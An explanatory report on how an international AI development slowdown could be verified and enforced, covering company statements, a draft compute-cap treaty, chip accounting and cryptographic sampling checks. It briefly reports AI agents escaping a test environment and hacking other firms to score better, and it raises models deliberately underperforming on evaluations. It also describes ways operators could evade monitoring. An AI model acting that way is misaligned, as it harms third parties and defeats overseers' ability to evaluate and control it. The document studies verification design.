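# Verifying an AI development slowdown: what forums of governments, companies and civil society would need to settle, and whether such forums bind

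## What a slowdown is, and what it means to verify and to bind

An AI development slowdown is a deliberate, joint reduction in the speed at which developers improve the most capable AI models. People in the field call these developers frontier companies, and in 2026 they are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others, some of them Chinese. In March 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory for a six-month pause in training models stronger than the best one at the time, but they did not pause. In 2026 many of those laboratories' leaders began asking for the means to slow down together.

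Every party to a joint slowdown has a reason to cheat, so the slowdown holds only if each party can check the others. They can't do that until they have agreed on what they are limiting.

### What a credible pause would need

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the companies' version of the problem on June 4, 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the piece, were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. They wrote that this had not happened yet, but that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase.

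Their conditions for a pause are demanding. Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." Anthropic expected that it would slow down or temporarily pause if systems for checking existed and other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The main condition is unmet because nobody has built those systems.

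Anthropic has said that one company could stop alone at once, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, argues that each company has the power to slow only itself. It also points out that Anthropic alone had entered agreements for computing power worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, spending planned on the assumption that development would be fast. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both hold back than if both press on, yet each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Verification matters because it lets a company sincerely promise to hold back for as long as it can see that the others are doing so.

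Anthropic also promised to organise conversations in the following months among policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish what came out of them. Six months later, it does not appear to have published anything from such meetings. It has described talks with outside groups, but those were about the moral formation of its models. The *AViD Workshop 2026*, a day of technical talks on how to check AI development without open access to the models, was a separate event under the names of FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and Longview Philanthropy.

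Some readers doubted the June proposal from the start. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet governance scholars, asked whether Anthropic was sincere about wanting input. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American. Others were suspicious of the timing, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that same week, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion (Reuters, 2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't make the proposal's conditions wrong.

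### From "untenable" to "we must"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had begun the year with the opposite view. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." He argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, he wrote, authoritarian states would keep going, and he saw no enforcement mechanism that could persuade them to hold back too. He thought at most a "slight moderation" was possible. Democracies could deny autocracies the chips they need, gain a few years' lead, and use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

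On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems to score better on a test. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The breach did much to turn a theoretical worry about control into a practical one for people inside AI companies.

A week later employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version has 1,171 signers, and later counts passed 1,200. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior safety staff at Google. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted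 the option of a pause, but did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause."

Meanwhile, two companies paused some work on their own, and no rival had to do the same. Nolan (2026) reported at the start of September that Anthropic had halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August.

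On September 12, Amodei (2026) reversed or nearly reversed his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do with greater abilities. He said he had seen little point in the 2023 proposal because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. Now, he thought, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have lasting, employee-like access to each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

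Most of this argument is about the value of extra time. It barely addresses January's other objection, that nobody could enforce a slowdown on an unwilling state.

Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had also said that development needs to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called the plan for evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Amodei thought some useful coordination between competitors was legally difficult and would need government support, while Altman said his company didn't have to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. President Trump pushed back against the whole idea.

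### How a frontier model is made

To see what anyone could check, it helps to know how companies build these models.

The process starts with chips, specialised processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Very few factories can make the best ones, which is why Amodei treated them as the lever in January. Companies install the chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling.

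The developer carries out a training run there. The model is essentially a very long list of numbers, and for weeks or months the chips work together to adjust those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting its training data. The work is usually measured in compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that rate for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. A limit on training is usually a limit on this total.

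Next, in post-training, the developer uses examples, feedback and practice tasks to teach the raw model to follow instructions, write working software or act as an agent. The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model for paying customers or the company's own researchers.

Each stage leaves traces, but later stages leave fainter ones. Chip factories have shipping records. Big data centres draw a lot of electricity and show up on satellite images. Large training runs keep many chips busy together for a long time. Post-training and inference are harder to pick out because they run on the same chips, and from outside, a data centre answering customers' questions can look much like one training a new model. Inference also matters more than it used to, because a company whose models do its research is using inference to make progress.

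*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) offers reasons to think that research can be inspected, even though it consists of people having ideas. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier. As AI takes over more of the research, watching those people will reveal less, so watching compute will matter more.

### Pause, pacing, cap and speed limit

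People use "slowdown" for several quite different things, and an inspector would have to look for something different in each case.

A pause is a temporary halt to a specified kind of development, such as all training runs above a certain size. It is the strictest form of slowdown and in one way the easiest to check, because any such run during the pause is a breach. A cap limits a quantity, most often the compute used in a single training run. Work below the limit continues, so an inspector has to measure how much compute a developer used and watch for developers splitting a large run into several small ones.

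In the current debate, a speed limit means a required waiting time, or a maximum rate, for using AI systems to build better AI systems. To verify compliance, an inspector needs to know what the models inside a company are doing and when, which satellite images cannot show.

Pacing is the loosest of the four terms and the one companies prefer. It means slowing capability gains enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei said it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Two honest inspectors with the same evidence could disagree about what counts as adequate, so an agreement on pacing depends much more than the other three on whoever settles disputes.

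It is already unclear whether a slowdown includes a pause. In June Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did so too. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," while still arguing for slowing down. The two statements may be compatible, because the June text concerns a temporary halt that everyone joins, and one of his reasons in November is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anyone negotiating with Anthropic would still want to ask whether it is offering a pause or only a slowdown.

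### Evidence, judgment and time

Verification means gathering evidence about another party's conduct and judging from it whether that party is keeping an agreement. A power meter can show that a data centre is running at full capacity, but someone still has to decide whether the cause is a forbidden training run or heavy customer demand. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* assigns this work to a "verification authority," for instance a technical body with staff from the signatory countries, and calls the employees who do the checks inspectors.

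Any verification system will sometimes miss real breaches and sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 data centres, five of which are breaking the rules, using a method that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. They will get four or five true alarms and about twenty false ones, so roughly four alarms in five will be wrong. Twenty false accusations could wreck an agreement between rivals who already distrust each other. If the inspectors require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, they will miss more of the real breaches. The solution is usually to add a second, independent kind of evidence, such as a visit to every site that the first method flags.

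Verification also has to detect a breach quickly, because proof is of little use to the other side if it arrives after the cheat has finished. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on pauses between two leading AI powers, points out that compute keeps growing even while everyone honours a pause, so the later a secret project starts, the faster it can do the same work. A verification system that is fast enough when the pause begins may therefore become too slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden advance takes a year on the computers a country has when the pause begins, and that the country's computing power doubles every year. Two years in, the same work takes about three months. Inspectors who need six months to detect a secret project would catch one started on the first day when it was half done, but would discover one started two years later only after it had succeeded.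 This example assumes that compute is what limits the secret project and that the cheat can divert new chips unnoticed.

Detectability is a lower standard than verifiability. A breach is detectable if it would leave signs that others could notice, even if those signs could never prove it. Anthropic thought even detection might be difficult for AI, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and their inputs have many innocent uses. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark still found encouragement in the Cold War, when bitter rivals limited their weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Anthropic cautioned that such arrangements took decades to build, and "we don't have that long."

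Enforcement, meaning what happens to a party once the others conclude that it cheated, is separate from verification. An agreement can be strong on one and lack the other. Politically, though, verification tends to come first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states' ability to reach any agreement on AI may depend on whether they can verify it.

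### Who sits at the table

The meetings that Anthropic promised would be a multi-stakeholder forum, a body in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society deliberate together. Such a forum may be a standing institution or a single event. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a three-day event of discussions and simulated crises among policymakers, technologists, business and labour representatives, faith communities and security experts. The resulting written brief is not binding.

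Only states have a seat and a vote in an intergovernmental negotiation, though companies may lobby and advise. An agreement that states sign can bind them under international law once they ratify it, and each state then has to bind its own companies through domestic law.

Some recent forums include both governments and companies. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI to a working lunch with national leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026, which Brookings calls unprecedented, and a new AI for Good Global Commission pairs chief executives with heads of state. Including both is practical for a slowdown because the companies know what is technically possible and only governments can compel a company that refuses. The risk is that the companies a limit would restrain also help write it.

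### Four tests of whether an agreement binds

Plenty of documents call themselves commitments. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Is there a written duty, clear enough that someone could break it?
2. Does anyone other than the party itself check?
3. Does a breach cost anything?
4. Did conduct change?

A food-safety code requires restaurant owners to keep chilled meat below a set temperature. An inspector checks the fridge with a thermometer, and if it is too warm, the restaurant can be fined or closed. If restaurants also keep their meat colder than they did before the code, all four answers are yes. Compliance would depend on the owner's conscience if nobody inspected the fridge, and the inspector's report would only be advice if no penalty could follow.

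The fourth question is the hardest to answer because conduct can change for reasons unrelated to an agreement, and can stay the same without anyone breaching it. The companies that paused training in the summer changed their conduct although they had no obligations to each other. *Pacing the Frontier* fails the first question because it is a request to a government and places no duty on its signers.

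Anthropic's case shows how hard it can be to judge whether a company has slowed down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing data that the company supplied and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Two weeks later, a group of public figures condemned the company in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The finding is in tension with Amodei's essay, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay came out, because METR was comparing the company with itself a year before, over a period that began four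 weeks before publication. There was also no agreed limit to compare the figure with.

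## A draft treaty that counts chips and caps training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a complete treaty that would set a binding limit on AI development, with numbers an inspector could check. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose position is that superintelligence, meaning AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, would most likely kill everyone if companies built it under present conditions. They say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they call their numbers best guesses.

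The treaty would cap training compute at a level so low that it works as a pause. The cap would last until someone could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues don't settle the conditions for lifting it, but they suggest a few. One is that researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, should first have a several-year record of solving problems in their field.

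The United States and China would run the agreement as the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Below the Council, a technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the numerical limits. Other countries would join the coalition but not necessarily the Council. Scher and colleagues want every country to join because they think an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by only the two powers would gain perhaps a couple of years.

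### What the treaty would ban, watch and leave alone

Every country in the coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and training data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be in the building, and either could refuse to let the run start. The draft's commentary on this article contradicts these rules, describing runs in this range as needing a report but no approval. Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without reporting it.

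Anyone can download many existing models, and no treaty can recall them, but making one much stronger would take a lot of compute. The draft therefore sets a separate limit for existing models, banning further training beyond 10^23 FLOP.

The cap is severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. The 100-day run worked out in the previous section would use 350 times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They settled for compute as a stand-in because anyone can add up the operations, and they set the cap low to leave a margin.

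The draft treaty would also require anyone who keeps more computing power in one cluster than 16 H100s provide to register it and accept monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that people in the field use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if a link faster than 25 gigabits a second joins them or if they work together on one job. A lower threshold would catch more cheats, but it would also cover more hobbyists and be harder to enforce. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier version in August 2025, with the threshold at eight chips. The published draft would let the technical body lower it to eight again.

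The compute limits and the cluster limit are meant to work together. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, half its top speed with low-precision, 8-bit numbers. At that rate, the largest unregistered cluster, which has sixteen H100s, performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. It would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and the cap of 10^24 in two years. If each chip managed only 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable estimate for 16-bit numbers, reaching the cap would take about five years. The cluster's owner could therefore complete a small reportable run undetected in about a week, but would need years to exceed the cap.

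Most current uses of AI could continue. Companies could keep running existing models, including ChatGPT, on chips housed where inspectors could monitor them. The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above the cap. Factories could keep making AI chips and selling them within the coalition, which would normally refuse to sell to anyone outside it. Scher and colleagues intend this to give countries a reason to join.

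### Accounting for the chips

A developer with chips that nobody knows about can ignore the cap, so the treaty depends on the count.

The draft treaty first requires owners to declare any chip cluster above the size threshold to their own government. Officials then collect the last few years of sales records from chip makers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from the firms that build servers around the chips, such as Dell and Supermicro. With these records, they can identify and contact a buyer that failed to declare its chips, such as a start-up that bought 64 and declared none. Each country sends the technical body a register of the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips, and updates it at least every 90 days.

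Next, the country gathers the chips into declared sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s can usually stay where it is, with cameras, seals and inspectors added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips to a larger monitored site. They would still own the chips and would use them over a network, as cloud customers do. After that, moving a chip requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so no one can hide chips by declaring them broken.

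Monitors would count new chips at the factory and follow them through packaging, testing and sale until someone installs them in a declared site. Any factory the monitors couldn't track would have to stop making the chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales records show a million H100s delivered to a country. Its register lists 940,000, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 20,000. The country has accounted for 96% of its chips, but anyone who had gathered the missing 40,000 in one place could reach the cap in seven hours. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues make the general point that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

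Satellite images and power use serve as cross-checks because they don't depend on anyone's honesty. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts and 100,000 draw 70 megawatts, before cooling. A site that size gives off a lot of heat and needs substations and transmission lines, which are visible even on public satellite images. A government could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and also visible. Some legitimate sites, such as aluminium smelters, look similar on these measures because they use comparable amounts of power. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre.

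Sixteen chips, by contrast, draw about 11 kilowatts, and no satellite will find them. The paper estimates that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. It is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are, and sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. In his talk, Scher said of the smaller sites that "maybe we can make it work." The 1,000-chip range is the worrying one because, at the paper's rate, 1,000 hidden chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year, thirty times the cap.

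Scher and colleagues plan to find the largest clusters first, as this table based on their figures shows.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
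| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None |

For thresholds of 10,000 chips and below, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size would reach the cap. But a cluster just below a threshold gets the next, much later deadline. One with 900 chips could reach the cap in 13 days but might go unmonitored until day 100. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to locate and gather every cluster above 16 chips.

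### A narrow supply chain, and the chips that have already left it

Counting new AI chips is the easy part because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. TSMC in Taiwan has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, and most of those processors are made on a type of production line that probably only two or three plants have. ASML is the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory they need. Inspectors at a handful of sites could count nearly all new AI chips, and a country would struggle to copy the whole supply chain in secret.

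Taiwan's political status complicates this. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party to the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Inspectors at chip factories can do nothing about chips that left years ago. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records can't be used to trace a chip once it enters the black market, so the draft includes slower methods. Police could pose as buyers or sellers, officials could monitor the repair trade, and governments could offer to buy the chips. The problem would also ease a little over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a hidden stock would shrink without new supplies.

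All of these methods depend on the government wanting to find the chips. If the government is hiding them, other countries have to rely on spies, inspections of suspicious sites and whistleblowers. The draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, because even a secret project needs many people to build and run it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already warned against relying on searches for secret data centres. They thought a state could too easily build one unnoticed or hide AI chips among other computers, and satellite images are unlikely to show which data centres hold AI chips. They recommended tracking chips from the factory onwards and searching for data centres as a supplement.

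### Which of the tools exist

Locating chips is one of three goals in that earlier report. The others are to show that chips in known places aren't being used in a large training run, and to certify that one country's tests of another's model are genuine. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each tool would take to develop and graded its feasibility.

Scher and Thiergart rated the tools for locating chips highest. They gave registers of owners, visits to count chips, cameras inside data centres and satellite images a high grade and a development time of under a year. These tools need access and staff more than new technology. A more advanced method would estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take two to four years to develop, mostly because a state that owns a chip might extract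 its secret key and use it to fake the response.

Showing what known chips are doing is harder. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power, but then nobody can use it. A better option is to slow the data links between small groups of chips, so that each group can still be used to answer customers' questions but the groups can't efficiently train a model together. This option was given under a year and a high grade, with a warning that better training methods might defeat it. Rerunning samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust was given one to five years and a medium grade. The next section explains these checks.

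The science needed to certify evaluations barely exists. Within one to four years, cryptography could show that the tested model is the one in use. But a developer might deliberately make the model underperform on the test, or the model might underperform deliberately on its own, and Scher and Thiergart thought it might be impossible to rule that out for sufficiently advanced systems. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, evaluators were still falling behind the models' abilities.

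Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the tools need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The draft treaty relies on this substitution, so verification could start with people and cameras if governments let foreign inspectors into buildings that hold commercial and military secrets.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins takes about 10^23 two years later, and 10^22 after a little more than four years. By then a developer could train it in a week on 16 unregistered chips without having to report anything. To keep the protection it started with, the coalition would have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters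 from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three, and eventually ordinary home computers would be able to train dangerous models.

Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own. A wholly different way of building AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

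Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on one model, weakens the cluster limit. Scher and Thiergart imagine a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if the split raised the cost by 30%, a government determined to cheat could afford it. The same method works against the 16-chip threshold. Eight clusters of 16 chips, bought for about $4 million, would reach the training cap in three months if they could work together without losing speed. The draft forbids this by counting chips that share a job as one cluster, but inspectors can't enforce that rule on chips they haven't found.

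A single model just over the cap would not be a disaster, since Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 methods. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year this way would take about 200 such clusters, or 3,200 chips, and cost around $100 million. Sales records ought to reveal a buyer of that many chips, though smuggled chips might not leave any records.

Scher and colleagues accept the objection, and their main reply is that the coalition must also stop methods from improving. The treaty would ban research into more efficient training, into training across scattered sites and into faster AI chips. In his talk, Scher called verifying this ban one of the plan's weak points.

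Their other reply is that the thresholds can be changed. The technical body would test models trained in the monitored band to see how capable a model can now be trained with a given amount of compute. In an emergency, its head could immediately lower a threshold for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower threshold.

Adjustable thresholds keep the treaty effective for longer, but lowering the cluster limit means finding smaller clusters, which are already the hardest to find. If the research ban fails, the treaty will probably fail within a few years.

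Another of the draft's assumptions became outdated even faster. The treaty limits training but leaves most inference alone because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control inference too, with more invasive checks. Amodei says AI has already begun to speed up its own development. A coalition that adopted the draft unchanged today would stop larger training runs, but the models already running might keep finding the efficiency gains that the treaty bans.

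### When a party cheats

Under the draft, a government that suspects another of a breach first asks it to explain. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the accuser isn't satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these visits a year. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

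This might work against a smaller country, but the United States and China both sit on the Council, which decides by consensus. Either could block an inspection on its own soil or a finding that it had cheated. The draft does not require members to stand aside in their own cases.

That leaves enforcement to the individual parties. Each of the two powers would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learns. Without asking the Council first, any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take protective actions, including sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Sanctions should come first unless time is short. A country that acts must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed, and the others promise not to retaliate.

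On paper, the penalty for a breach could hardly be more severe. In practice, its force as a deterrent depends on whether Washington would bomb a Chinese data centre, or Beijing an American one, and each would have good reason to doubt that the other would. False alarms also become much more serious when one could end in an air strike. Scher and colleagues answer that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says, so it is safer to write down in advance when force is acceptable. They also think that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to use force. That claim is about leaders who share MIRI's view of the risk, and they concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

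A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Among other measures, they suggest that the United States and China install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

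Some objections would stand even if all of this worked. Amodei's objection that stopping AI development is undesirable, as well as infeasible, applies to this treaty too. Governments would also gain new powers to track chips and researchers. In the conference version, Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk," gives up the American lead and could leak secrets through inspections. They reply that without it, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence, which they consider a far greater threat to freedom. That reply will persuade mainly people who expect superintelligence soon.

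The opposite complaint is that the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips intact. A country that openly broke the agreement might be able to start a forbidden training run quickly. If the coalition had scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues kept both because people get so much value from running today's models.

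They don't expect anyone to sign soon, so they also describe smaller steps. The United States and China could start with a joint declaration and limited reports on their chips, then tell each other confidentially where their data centres are and give notice of very large training runs. Even a much weaker agreement would need the same information, because nobody can check a cap on training without knowing roughly where the chips are.

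## Verification equipment inside data centres

Even when a country has declared all its data centres, other countries need to know what the chips inside are doing. The operator could open its computers to foreign inspectors, but that would expose the models, data and code that rivals most want to steal. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in their July 2025 report from Oxford.

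Harack and colleagues propose privacy-preserving verification, meaning checks that confirm a party kept a rule without revealing its model, data or code. It would need simple recording devices in every declared data centre, and a separate data centre on neutral ground that both sides have inspected and neither controls. They designed it for hard conditions, assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve fast, and that a treaty might have to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

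### Recording the work without revealing it

The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically recover the file from the string or find another file with the same string. A company can therefore hand over the string today and the file next year, and anyone can recompute the string to check whether the file has changed.

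Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce these commitments. One uses confidential computing, a security feature that some leading AI chips already have. The chip runs the work in a sealed-off area and issues a certificate identifying the code it ran, with commitments to the input and output data. The other uses new devices on the network cables, which produce commitments to all the traffic that passes through them. Because AI chips exchange too much data to record in full, the devices would cover only what enters and leaves the whole building, or a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together. Inspectors would first confirm that the building has no other connections, and cameras and sensors would then monitor for tampering.

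*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for a device that sits on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes the content of every message and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An operator could still smuggle information out through the timing of messages or the parts of their labels that a sender can fill in freely, so the device evens out the timing and overwrites those parts.

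Neither the operator nor the verifier has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. When the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together in a way that prevents either from biasing the result.

The operator has to store the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires, since the verifier may ask for any of it. Cankaya and colleagues also acknowledge that a recorder at the boundary can't directly stop hidden work. The recorder makes it harder to get the results out, but an operator could train a forbidden model and keep it in the building until quitting the agreement. Recorders on the cables between the chips would help close that gap, and the same team is studying them.

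### Drawing samples and rerunning them

Suppose a company declares that it used a group of chips on Tuesday to answer customers' questions with an approved model. After the company has committed to Tuesday's records, the verifier picks some of them at random. The company sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre, where software recomputes the hashes to confirm the data is genuine. The software then runs the same questions through the approved model and checks that the answers match.

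To check a training run, the verification equipment could start from a saved copy of the partly trained model, repeat the next few training steps on the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Further programs test whether the work followed the agreed rules. Both sides learn the verdict, and the centre deletes the data.

Some of the verifier's tests have to stay secret, because a developer who knew them could prepare for them. But the operator may worry that a dishonest verifier could write a test whose verdicts leak secrets. Harack and colleagues would let both sides inspect the equipment and the code that runs the tests, while keeping some of the test content hidden.

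Rerunning everything would take roughly as much computing as the original work, so the verifier relies on samples. If a share p of the records breaks the rule, and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has probability p of catching the cheating, n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching it, however much work the data centre does in total. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which catch misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% probability.

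But the same share amounts to more computing power at a bigger site. The table below assumes a site with 100,000 H100s and uses two figures from MIRI's draft treaty, a rate of 10^15 operations a second per chip and a cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run.

| Share of the site's work that is hidden training | Equivalent in chips | Time to reach the cap | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
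| 10% | 10,000 | 28 hours | about 30 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 12 days | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 116 days | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3.2 years | about 30,000 |

In every row, the verifier needs about 26 checks a day to have a 95% chance of catching the run by the time it reaches the cap. That is very few for a site this size. The main difficulty is that the formula makes several assumptions that a cheat would try to violate.

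The most important assumption is that the records are complete. Unrecorded work can't turn up in a sample, however many samples the verifier draws. The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which records the verifier will choose, and that every check of a bad record exposes it. If checks expose only half of the bad records they examine, the 95% in the first example falls to 78%. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a breach that appears in very few records. If it appears in only one record among a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

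The last assumption is that honest work always passes the check, and at present it doesn't. Computers round their numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI chips split their sums among many small processors and don't always add in the same order, so an honest rerun can come out slightly different. The verifier therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a cheat can try to hide information within it. If 1% of honest records still failed, 300 checks would produce about three false mismatches, the same as the number of real mismatches expected from a company cheating on 1% of its work.

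A mismatch is therefore a reason to look more closely. The verifier can rerun the record, draw more samples from the same chips or ask the operator to explain. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral data centres, so that a second can repeat a disputed check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can make an operator's refusal to produce the data a breach in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may already presume the worst when a state won't cooperate.

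### Telling training from inference by the electric current

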